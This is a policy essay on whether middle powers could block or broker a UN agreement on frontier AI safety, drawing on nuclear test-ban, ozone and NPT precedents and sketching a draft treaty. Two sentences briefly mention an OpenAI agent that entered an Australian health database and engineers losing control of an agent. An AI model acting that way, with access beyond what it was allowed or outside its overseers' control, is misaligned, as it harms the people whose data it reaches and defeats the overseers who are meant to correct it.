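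Governments negotiated the nuclear test ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that then had 61 members and decided by consensus. All five declared nuclear powers supported the text. India and Iran said they would not sign it as it stood, partly because the nuclear powers had not committed to a timetable for dismantling their weapons, according to The Independent's *India blocks treaty to ban N-tests*. India's negotiator, Arundhati Ghose, told the Conference in August 1996 that the draft did not meet the mandate members had agreed in 1994, according to a UN press release republished by ScienceBlog (1996).

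India then refused to join a consensus, so the Conference could not even send the text to New York. Negotiators gave up on 22 August, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website on the history of nuclear weapons.

Australia bypassed the Conference by putting the treaty to the General Assembly as a draft resolution. "We regret that it had to be done this way," said its UN ambassador, Richard Butler (IPS's *Nuclear Test Ban Will Come Before United Nations* (1996)). About 127 states co-sponsored the draft. India's ambassador, Prakash Shah, promised to work against it and to tell the world how the clause on entry into force had come about (United Nations' *Press Conference by Permanent Representative of India* (1996)).

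On 10 September the Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Only Bhutan and Libya joined India in voting against it, according to another UN press release on ScienceBlog (1996). India's veto in Geneva had delayed the treaty by less than three weeks.

The clause that Shah complained about gave India a second veto. Under it, the treaty takes effect only when 44 listed states, all of which had nuclear reactors, have ratified it. India saw this as an attempt to force it to join and said it would never sign. Twenty years later the treaty was still not in force, because eight of the 44 had not ratified it. ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomats' recollections, lists them as China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States, which had signed, and India, North Korea and Pakistan, which had not. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, bringing the number to nine.

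India is therefore one of several obstacles, and the treaty would still not be in force if India ratified it tomorrow. But India's refusal gave other states a reason to hold back. Pakistan, for example, long said it would not sign before India did.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has been of some use even though it has not entered into force. Its signatories built a worldwide network of stations that detects nuclear explosions, and only North Korea is known to have carried out a test explosion since India and Pakistan did in 1998. An AI institution could likewise start developing tests for AI systems and collecting incident reports before a treaty took effect.

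The clause that decides when an AI treaty takes effect would largely determine who could block it. If the treaty required ratification by every state with large AI data centres, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might each have a veto, as well as the United States and China. If it required a fixed number of ratifications from any states, no middle power could stop it alone. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which needed 50 ratifications from any states, took effect in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it, so it has not removed any warheads. A frontier AI treaty without the United States or China would have much the same weakness.

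### What middle powers could withhold outside the UN

Governments can also obstruct an agreement by declining to help it work. They control data centre sites, mineral deposits, access to their markets and the cooperation of their courts. Few have linked any of these to frontier AI safety, so what follows is mostly about what they could do.

A country that hosts large data centres could stay out of an agreement and let companies train models there under looser rules. This is probably the most direct way for a middle power to undermine a limit on training. The Gulf states have the money and energy to do this, but the United States can refuse export licences for the processors, so they would need its approval or good enough Chinese chips. The scale is also limited, since only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers is outside the United States and China.

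South Africa and DR Congo both brought up critical minerals when they asked for a larger role in AI. Tantalum would give more leverage than cobalt, since manufacturers use it in the capacitors that steady the power supply in servers and phones, and DR Congo and Rwanda mine more than half of the world's supply. But the two countries are in conflict with each other, and an embargo would hurt other industries as well as AI. China's restrictions on gallium and germanium exports since 2023 worried chipmakers because China dominates the refining as well as the mining. Most African producers export ore or partly processed metal, much of it to China, so an embargo would hurt Chinese refiners before it affected American AI labs.

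An embargo by mineral exporters might slow data centre construction or win a concession, but it would not stop Washington and Beijing from reaching an agreement. Exporters could use it more effectively to join negotiations than to block them.

Rich middle powers hold the strongest positions in the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals, and Korean companies make most of the advanced memory. An agreement that limited training by counting chips would need those governments to report where the equipment went. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) argues that leverage at such chokepoints is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable where AI most threatens middle powers' standing. Winter-Levy wants middle powers to use it to keep access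 to American models after the June 2026 cut-off, which came less than two weeks after Anthropic had extended its Mythos model to institutions in fifteen partner countries. A government that uses its leverage to keep that access has little left for obstructing American diplomacy.

AI developers would be reluctant to leave markets as large as India and Brazil. Brazil has shown that one large market can make a company comply. After its Supreme Court suspended X in August 2024, the company appointed a legal representative, paid its fines and was back online in October. The Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media* argues that smaller democracies can also set conditions for AI companies that operate within their borders.

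Countries can use control over access to their markets to help or hinder an agreement. A regulator could strengthen common testing rules by refusing untested models, or weaken them by accepting those models and giving developers customers elsewhere. Controlling market access does not protect a country against models that are not on sale. For example, it could not have kept out the OpenAI agent that entered an Australian health database.

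After an incident, investigators may need another country's courts and police to help them obtain server logs, witnesses or a suspect. India has long stayed outside the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, the main treaty on such cooperation, partly because it had no role in drafting it. Brazil had a similar complaint but joined in 2022. If India also stayed outside an incident-reporting agreement, it would weaken the agreement but not block it. The other members could still share warnings, but they would have less evidence whenever an AI agent passed through Indian systems.

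### Whether only the United States and China can block

There is a strong argument that a refusal by middle powers would matter little, because developers build frontier models in only two countries, the United States and China. The columnist Gideon Rachman writes in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Newman (2026) argues in *The table Carney wants a seat at?* that private firms are writing the rules of the AI era, which would leave even the US government with less control than it appears to have.

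Middle powers cannot control what the United States and China, the main developers of frontier AI, agree to. If the United States rejects mandatory testing, the votes of the other 192 UN member states will not get inspectors into American laboratories. If the United States and China agreed to warn each other about runaway AI agents, no middle power could prevent it.

But the argument is weaker for agreements that need many members. A UN institution needs a budget, and 65 states can refuse one. A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which Dario Amodei proposed to the Security Council, would have to cover users everywhere, because people can misuse a model far from where it was built. How much such agreements depend on middle powers will vary with the gap between the best systems and cheaper or open alternatives, which Winter-Levy calls the "frontier premium". If the gap is wide,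 dangerous capabilities stay in a few American and Chinese data centres, and two governments can control most of the risk. If it is narrow, people in Lagos or Jakarta can run models that are nearly as capable, and an agreement without Nigeria and Indonesia would leave much of the risk uncovered.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) takes a position between the two, arguing that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone but that together they can keep some real choice. This view fits voting, where a single state rarely matters but a group of 65 does. It fits the treaty stage less well, because a badly written clause can give one listed state as much power as a superpower.

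Supporters of an agreement can also bypass a block, as Australia did in 1996. The Paris Call of November 2026 needed no UN vote. According to the Élysée, governments, researchers and developers committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed and promised shutdown mechanisms, though the French safety group CeSIA said that the text lacks teeth (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Canada and the Canadian developer Cohere also joined (Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). A middle power that blocked a text at the UN might therefore find the same measures in a document it had no part in writing, an outcome most middle powers say they want to avoid.

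### Which objections are refusals

Few of the objections on record are refusals, meaning that the government would accept nothing short of dropping the measure. An objection is a condition if the government could accept the measure with different wording, a different forum or something in return.

| State | Objection on record | Refusal or condition | What might meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Will not regulate AI pre-emptively | Refusal of mandatory testing before release | Possibly rules that apply only after harm |
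| Nigeria | Will not surrender its technological future to "paranoia" | Probably a refusal of a slowdown, with no stated view on testing | Rules that do not delay access |
| Singapore | Thinks it too late for a pause | Refusal of a pause only | Its own proposal for a convention |
| India | Every nation may develop its own models | Refusal of a closed list of developers, condition for other rules | The same tests for every developer |
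| Pakistan | Pacing must not become gatekeeping | Condition | Decisions in UN forums open to all |
| Indonesia | Governance must not limit access | Condition | Technology transfer |
| Brazil | Wants the UN at the centre and room for national law | Condition | A UN text that leaves enforcement to national regulators |
| South Africa | Wants investment alongside safeguards | Condition | Funding on the same timetable |
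| Zambia | No secure money for poorer countries to take part | Condition | A travel and participation fund |

Barbados is among the states that set conditions. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the Assembly that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape", as quoted by Jahangir and Hendrix. This demand is about who takes part, so an open negotiation would meet it.

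Argentina is the clearest case of refusal, but it has not tried to use its power to block. In 2024 it could have called for a vote on the Global Digital Compact, but instead it dissociated itself after the Assembly had adopted the text, so its objection had no consequences for the other members. Nigeria has more potential influence because it could make it harder for the African Group to agree on a text, though it would need a dispute over something more specific than "paranoia".

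A condition can become a refusal if nobody is willing to meet it. India's 1996 demand for a disarmament timetable was formally a condition, but the five nuclear powers were never likely to accept it, and India did not join the treaty. Iran had objected on similar grounds but signed within weeks, although it has never ratified. An outsider could not have told from the wording of their objections that summer which of the two was prepared to give way.

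Some of the conditions for an AI agreement would be easy to meet. Sponsors could negotiate in the UN, apply the same tests to everyone and pay for delegates' travel without weakening any safeguard. Other conditions could obstruct an agreement, as demands for a disarmament timetable did in earlier arms control talks. India wants to close the capacity gaps first, and no donor has offered enough money for that. The South Centre's request that governments mandate technology sharing would be even harder to meet, since American and Chinese companies own most of the technology. If the Group of 77 made either demand a precondition for testing rules, it would have the votes to hold up a new institution's budget for as long as it stayed united.

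## How middle powers could broker an agreement on frontier AI

Brokering an agreement takes more work than blocking one, which a government can do by voting against it or refusing to cooperate. A broker drafts text that others are willing to negotiate from, finds an exchange of concessions that both sides prefer to no agreement, and persuades at least part of its own bloc to accept the deal. Chairing the talks helps, as it did Costa Rica and Spain in 2025, but other delegations can also broker a deal by giving the chair a usable draft. Two agreements from the 1990s, on the ozone layer and on nuclear weapons, are useful precedents.

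### The ozone fund of 1990

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. China and India did not join. They had 37% of the world's people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990), and few of those people owned a refrigerator yet. If both countries had met future demand with CFCs, they could have offset much of the rich countries' cuts.

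India considered the Protocol discriminatory and wanted money and access to the substitutes that Western companies were developing. The dispute peaked at a meeting in London in June 1990. The UN Environment Programme's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records one developing country's complaint that rich governments could legislate to stop transfers of harmful technology but said they could not guarantee transfers of harmless technology. AI presents a close parallel, since the US government can order a company to cut off foreign users, while UN resolutions leave technology transfer to "mutually agreed terms".

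Under the London deal, rich countries would stop using CFCs by 2000 and developing countries ten years later. A Multilateral Fund of up to $240 million over three years, a quarter of it from the United States, would pay the extra cost of switching. Governments also promised to take "every practicable step" to transfer substitutes on fair terms.

In case the help never arrived, the parties then wrote into the treaty that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on receiving the money and technology. A country that could not meet its obligations for lack of help could notify the secretariat, and nobody could start non-compliance proceedings against it until the parties had considered its case.

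The bargain also covered control of the fund. Its first executive committee had seven developed and seven developing countries. Finland was chair, Mexico was vice-chair and Brazil was a member. If the parties could not reach consensus on the fund, a decision needed two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so neither group could outvote the other.

India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, had clashed with the United States over the revisions, but she then said that the new text met many of India's concerns and recommended joining. India joined in 1992. Seventeen countries joined in the year after the London meeting, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*.

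Countries that turned down the offer and stayed out would lose suppliers and customers, because members had to ban CFC imports from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990) records that Mostafa Tolba, the agency's Egyptian head, proposed the draft decision that created the fund, so the main text did not come from a middle power. Finland and Mexico had more influence afterwards, when the committee had to make the fund work.

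The ozone deal is an imperfect model for AI. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, doubts that it transfers even to other environmental problems, and the parties to the protocol wrote that its fund set no precedent for those problems. An Indian family gave up nothing by using a CFC-free refrigerator. But an AI model that helps a hospital's engineers secure its network may also help an attacker, so nobody can supply a harmless substitute. India also had more leverage over ozone than it has over AI, because its future CFC use could have ruined the agreement.

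### South Africa and the nuclear treaty in 1995

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970, and after 25 years its members had to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. The United States, its allies and Russia wanted to make it permanent. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, preferred fixed periods because the prospect of expiry gave them leverage over five nuclear powers that had promised to pursue disarmament.

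South Africa had credibility with both sides. It had built six nuclear devices, dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and its new government under Nelson Mandela had close ties with the developing world. Its diplomats first favoured extending the treaty for renewable periods, with a vote before each renewal. *Birth of a norm champion* (Onderco and Van Wyk, 2019) quotes a memorandum from February 1995 that recommended staying flexible so that South Africa "could act as the broker".

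South Africa's Deputy President, Thabo Mbeki, overruled the diplomats about two weeks before the 1995 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). He chose to support extending the treaty indefinitely, with a set of principles that members could use to judge the nuclear powers. Two officials drafted the principles overnight. One of them recalls that the list covered a ban on nuclear tests, a ban on making material for bombs, and cuts in arsenals (du Preez 2026, *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*).

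The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, asked South Africa to turn its proposal into a draft. About 25 delegations negotiated the text in private through 11 versions. In May the members adopted three decisions without a vote. They covered permanent extension, the principles and a stronger system of regular reviews. Rauf and Johnson, in *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension*, call the decisions "interlinked but not conditional".

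South Africa had much less success with its own bloc, the Non-Aligned Movement, which it had joined only in 1994. It could not persuade the other members to support permanent extension, but it helped prevent them from adopting a common position in favour of 25-year periods. That was enough, because delegations that might have opposed permanent extension together arrived without a joint mandate.

Its effect on the final result is disputed. Canada said it had 103 signatures for indefinite extension, more than the roughly 90 needed for a majority. Du Preez doubts that all the signatories would have voted that way in public, and two advocacy groups counted only 63 to 73 firm supporters. Onderco and Van Wyk conclude that the extension would probably have passed even against South African opposition, but after a bitter fight and without the principles. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research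 group, thought American pressure had also influenced Mbeki, but du Preez found no evidence of it.

When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was extended indefinitely in 1995, the nuclear powers got a permanent treaty immediately, while the other members got promises. The test ban that followed in 1996 has never entered into force, and governments have not negotiated the treaty on bomb material. The extension did not depend on disarmament, whereas the 1990 amendment to the Montreal Protocol on ozone had made developing countries' duties depend on the help they received. Middle powers that agree to AI safety rules in return for access would be wise to copy the ozone clause.

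### An exchange of safety duties for access

Governments at the UN have already voiced most of the demands that an AI agreement could trade against each other, though usually without proposing a trade. Some want testing and incident reports, while others fear that strict rules will shut them out. At the Security Council meeting in September 2026, DR Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users", according to Dunya News. The prime minister of Bangladesh asked the General Assembly for affordable access and technology transfer, Jahangir and Hendrix report. A broker could offer these governments guaranteed access and a role in making the rules if they accept common safety duties.

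In January 2026 the NYU Center on International Cooperation proposed that governments negotiate a framework with annexes that would combine common evaluation of frontier models with fairer access. Each government would keep its regulatory sovereignty.

Most of the safety duties would fall on companies in the United States and China, while most of the benefits would go to other countries, so middle powers would need to contribute something. They could admit only tested models to their markets, investigate misuse on their territory, share incident reports, and refuse to host training that evades the rules. The US and Chinese governments would get earlier warnings, and their companies would face one set of tests instead of dozens.

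"Guaranteed access" also needs a definition. It could mean that a government must give notice and state a safety reason before denying a participating country a model that has passed the common tests. After the American cut-off of June 2026, Washington did not restore foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model until 1 July, according to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's *Access is Not Safety*. Under the guarantee, Washington could still have restricted a model with dangerous cyber abilities, but it would have had to give notice and justify the decision.

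### A worked example

No government has proposed the following draft. It combines ideas already on record and borrows its financial rules from the ozone fund.

- **Testing.** Developers of the most capable models test them for dangerous abilities, in secure environments, before release. Independent evaluators check the results. The same tests apply to every developer, and national regulators enforce them.
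- **Incident reporting.** A government that learns of a serious incident warns affected countries and a common contact point within three days.
- **Standards institution.** A UN body writes the tests and decides which models need them. Developed and developing countries hold equal numbers of seats, and neither group can outvote the other. The body cannot license or stop a model.
- **Capacity fund.** The fund pays for evaluation centres, computing time and travel to meetings. Developing countries' duties depend on its payments, and members receive the access guarantee.

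The table shows what six governments have said about each clause. "Conditional" means a government could probably accept the clause if the draft addressed a concern it has stated. A government that has not commented on a clause does not necessarily oppose it. Endorsing the 2023 Bletchley Declaration does not count as support, because the declaration did not commit governments to mandatory rules.

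| State | Testing | Incident reporting | Standards institution | Capacity fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Silent | Silent | Conditional on a UN home | Supported |
| India | Conditional on equal rules for all | Silent | Conditional on control by governments | Supported |
| South Africa | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Pakistan | Conditional on no gatekeeping | Silent | Conditional on a forum open to all | Supported |
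| Nigeria | Silent | Silent | Silent | Supported through the Group of 77 |
| United States | Opposed | Conditional, prefers to deal with China directly | Opposed | Silent, but would probably oppose the access guarantee |

Several of these marks are judgements. Brazil, India and Pakistan have asked for capacity-building or access, but their leaders have not endorsed this kind of fund. The conditions listed for India are drawn from both its statements on AI and its record on arms control. Brazil has said nothing about incident reporting, but that may change if its AI bill becomes law.

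Only the United States opposes any clause outright. Four of the six governments have yet to take a position on incident reporting, more than on any other clause. A broker could start there, since governments that have said nothing in public can agree without appearing to retreat.

The clauses can be combined in different ways, and the choice affects who would stay.

| Version | Main features | Likely losses among the six |
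|---|---|---|
| Strict | International inspectors, duties from the first day, money later | United States, probably India and Nigeria, perhaps Brazil and Pakistan |
| Linked | All four clauses as drafted, with duties and money on the same timetable | United States, perhaps Nigeria |
| Minimal | Incident warnings and a voluntary fund only | Perhaps none |
| Split | Incident warnings and a voluntary fund for everyone, with testing, the institution and the access guarantee in an optional annex | Perhaps none from the core, but the United States and perhaps Nigeria from the annex |

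The minimal version would probably lose the fewest states, but nobody would have to test a model. The split version keeps as many states in the core and puts testing rules in an annex for those that want them. Governments might take the money and never join the annex, so the annex should also contain the access guarantee, which a country would then receive only by accepting the testing rules.

Even under the linked and split versions, inspectors would not enter American laboratories, but American companies would have to show test results in any country that joined the testing rules and enforced them.

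The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, who co-chair the second Global Dialogue, now hold the formal drafting role. Brazil, India or South Africa could give them a text, as South Africa did for Dhanapala in 1995. South Africa has the fullest record of support for all four clauses, but it no longer has the good relations with Washington that it had then. South Korea has those relations but has said little about testing, so the two could work together. A draft would have to circulate before the Dialogue in May 2027 to influence the review of the Global Digital Compact that September. Switzerland will host an AI summit in Geneva in June, where governments could test support for the draft outside the UN.

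### Proposals for middle-power coalitions

Much current work on middle powers is about cooperation outside the UN. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued that democratic middle powers could work together to counter the breakdown of the world order. *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity* (Emerson, 2026) argues that the European Union and its members would have to play a major part. Such a coalition could draft an agreement quickly, but it would have trouble speaking for the Group of 77.

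Some Canadian specialists want their country to lead a coalition on AI safety. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* (2026) quotes an unnamed policy advocate who said that staff at several American laboratories also wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate". This is one person's second-hand account. The same month, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States, and Carney reportedly agreed that Washington could lead one.

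A more ambitious proposal is for middle powers to build frontier models together. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that mid-sized economies must otherwise depend on foreign systems or fall behind. Its signatories include Yoshua Bengio and K. VijayRaghavan, a former principal scientific adviser to India's government.

The Blueprint estimates that in October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 H100s, an advanced Nvidia processor, while China had 231,000 and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 combined. It projects that the cost of a leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. A dozen countries could share the 2028 cluster for less than $2 billion each, but they would also have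 to pay for continuous research and the next cluster.

The plan assumes that Europe will build its planned computing centres, that partners can match the leaders through better methods without matching their spending, and that researchers will move. To support the last assumption, Abecassis and colleagues note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This count is generous because it includes researchers born in countries such as India or France who now work in California and may have no intention of leaving.

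Spending has also risen since the Blueprint cited forecasts that American companies would invest more than $300 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025. Brookings expects five American companies alone to exceed $700 billion in capital spending in 2026, much of it on AI. Brookings advises middle powers to concentrate on uses in critical and regulated sectors, where security and legal control matter more than cost.

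Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey favour a partnership, although Europe has about a tenth as much computing power as the United States. They put some hope in distributed training, which lets data centres in different countries train one model together, but developers have not yet demonstrated its newest techniques at the largest scale.

The main safety objection is that a joint project would add a competitor to the race. Its engineers could lose control of an agent as OpenAI's did, and American and Chinese laboratories could cite the new rival as a reason to hurry. Supporters reply that governments would have a say in training and could choose caution over speed. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that this would not make the partnership "safety-leaning by default". A project meant to keep up with the frontier has a reason to cut corners when it falls behind.

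A joint laboratory would also give its members something to bargain with and an alternative to American models, but other governments might stop seeing them as neutral. Members could reduce this risk by accepting the draft's testing rules before training any models.

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* takes the opposite approach, proposing that middle powers form a coalition to deter anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The premise is that middle powers have little control over how the superpowers handle the danger. This lack of control makes deterrence attractive but also hard to carry out. Most governments that spoke in September 2026 did not even ask for a pause.

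### The case against brokering

The first objection to trying is that a broker needs two sides that want a deal, and the American government rejects the UN forum and much of the concern about AI behind it. President Trump said of AI at the General Assembly that the United States would "encourage it, not rein it in", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), and he has called warnings about AI a "hoax". In 1995, by contrast, the United States badly wanted the NPT extended, and Vice-President Al Gore told American diplomats to work closely with the South Africans.

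Middle powers also disagree with one another, as the objections of Nigeria, Argentina and India show. Du Preez believes the blocs have weakened since the 1990s. He describes relations between middle powers and nuclear-armed states as "poisonous" and thinks newer groups such as BRICS have undermined the Non-Aligned Movement's cohesion.

Finally, the United States and China could make a deal without anyone else. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by those two countries limit the scale of training and have inspectors track AI chips. If frontier development stays in the two countries, such a deal would control it more directly than a UN text would.

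Disagreement among middle powers is the easiest objection to answer. South Africa brokered a nuclear agreement in 1995 without uniting the Non-Aligned Movement, and most of the recorded objections about AI are conditions that a draft could meet. In 2000, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa worked together in the New Agenda Coalition, which won a commitment from the nuclear powers to 13 practical steps towards disarmament. The nuclear powers later neglected those steps, which is another reason to make the parts of an AI bargain depend on each other.

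American opposition is harder to overcome. A broker can start with incident reporting, the least objectionable clause, because Washington has been willing to deal with Beijing on it. It can also prepare a text for a later administration. American policy on UN texts about AI changed completely between 2024 and 2026 and could change again after Trump's term ends in January 2029. But frontier models are improving fast, and even a good draft may regulate the wrong thing after two years. Until Washington changes course, a broker can realistically hope for common tests in participating markets and a wider warning system, but not control over American model training.

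Middle powers might still have a role after a bilateral deal between the United States and China. The NPT grew out of matching American and Soviet drafts in 1967, and Mexico and other states without nuclear weapons then won stronger wording on peaceful nuclear technology and disarmament. The two superpowers accepted the changes because they needed other countries to agree not to build nuclear weapons. The United States and China would likewise need other countries if they wanted to stop people elsewhere from misusing AI. If they wanted only to avoid accidents between their own laboratories, they would have little reason to include anyone else.
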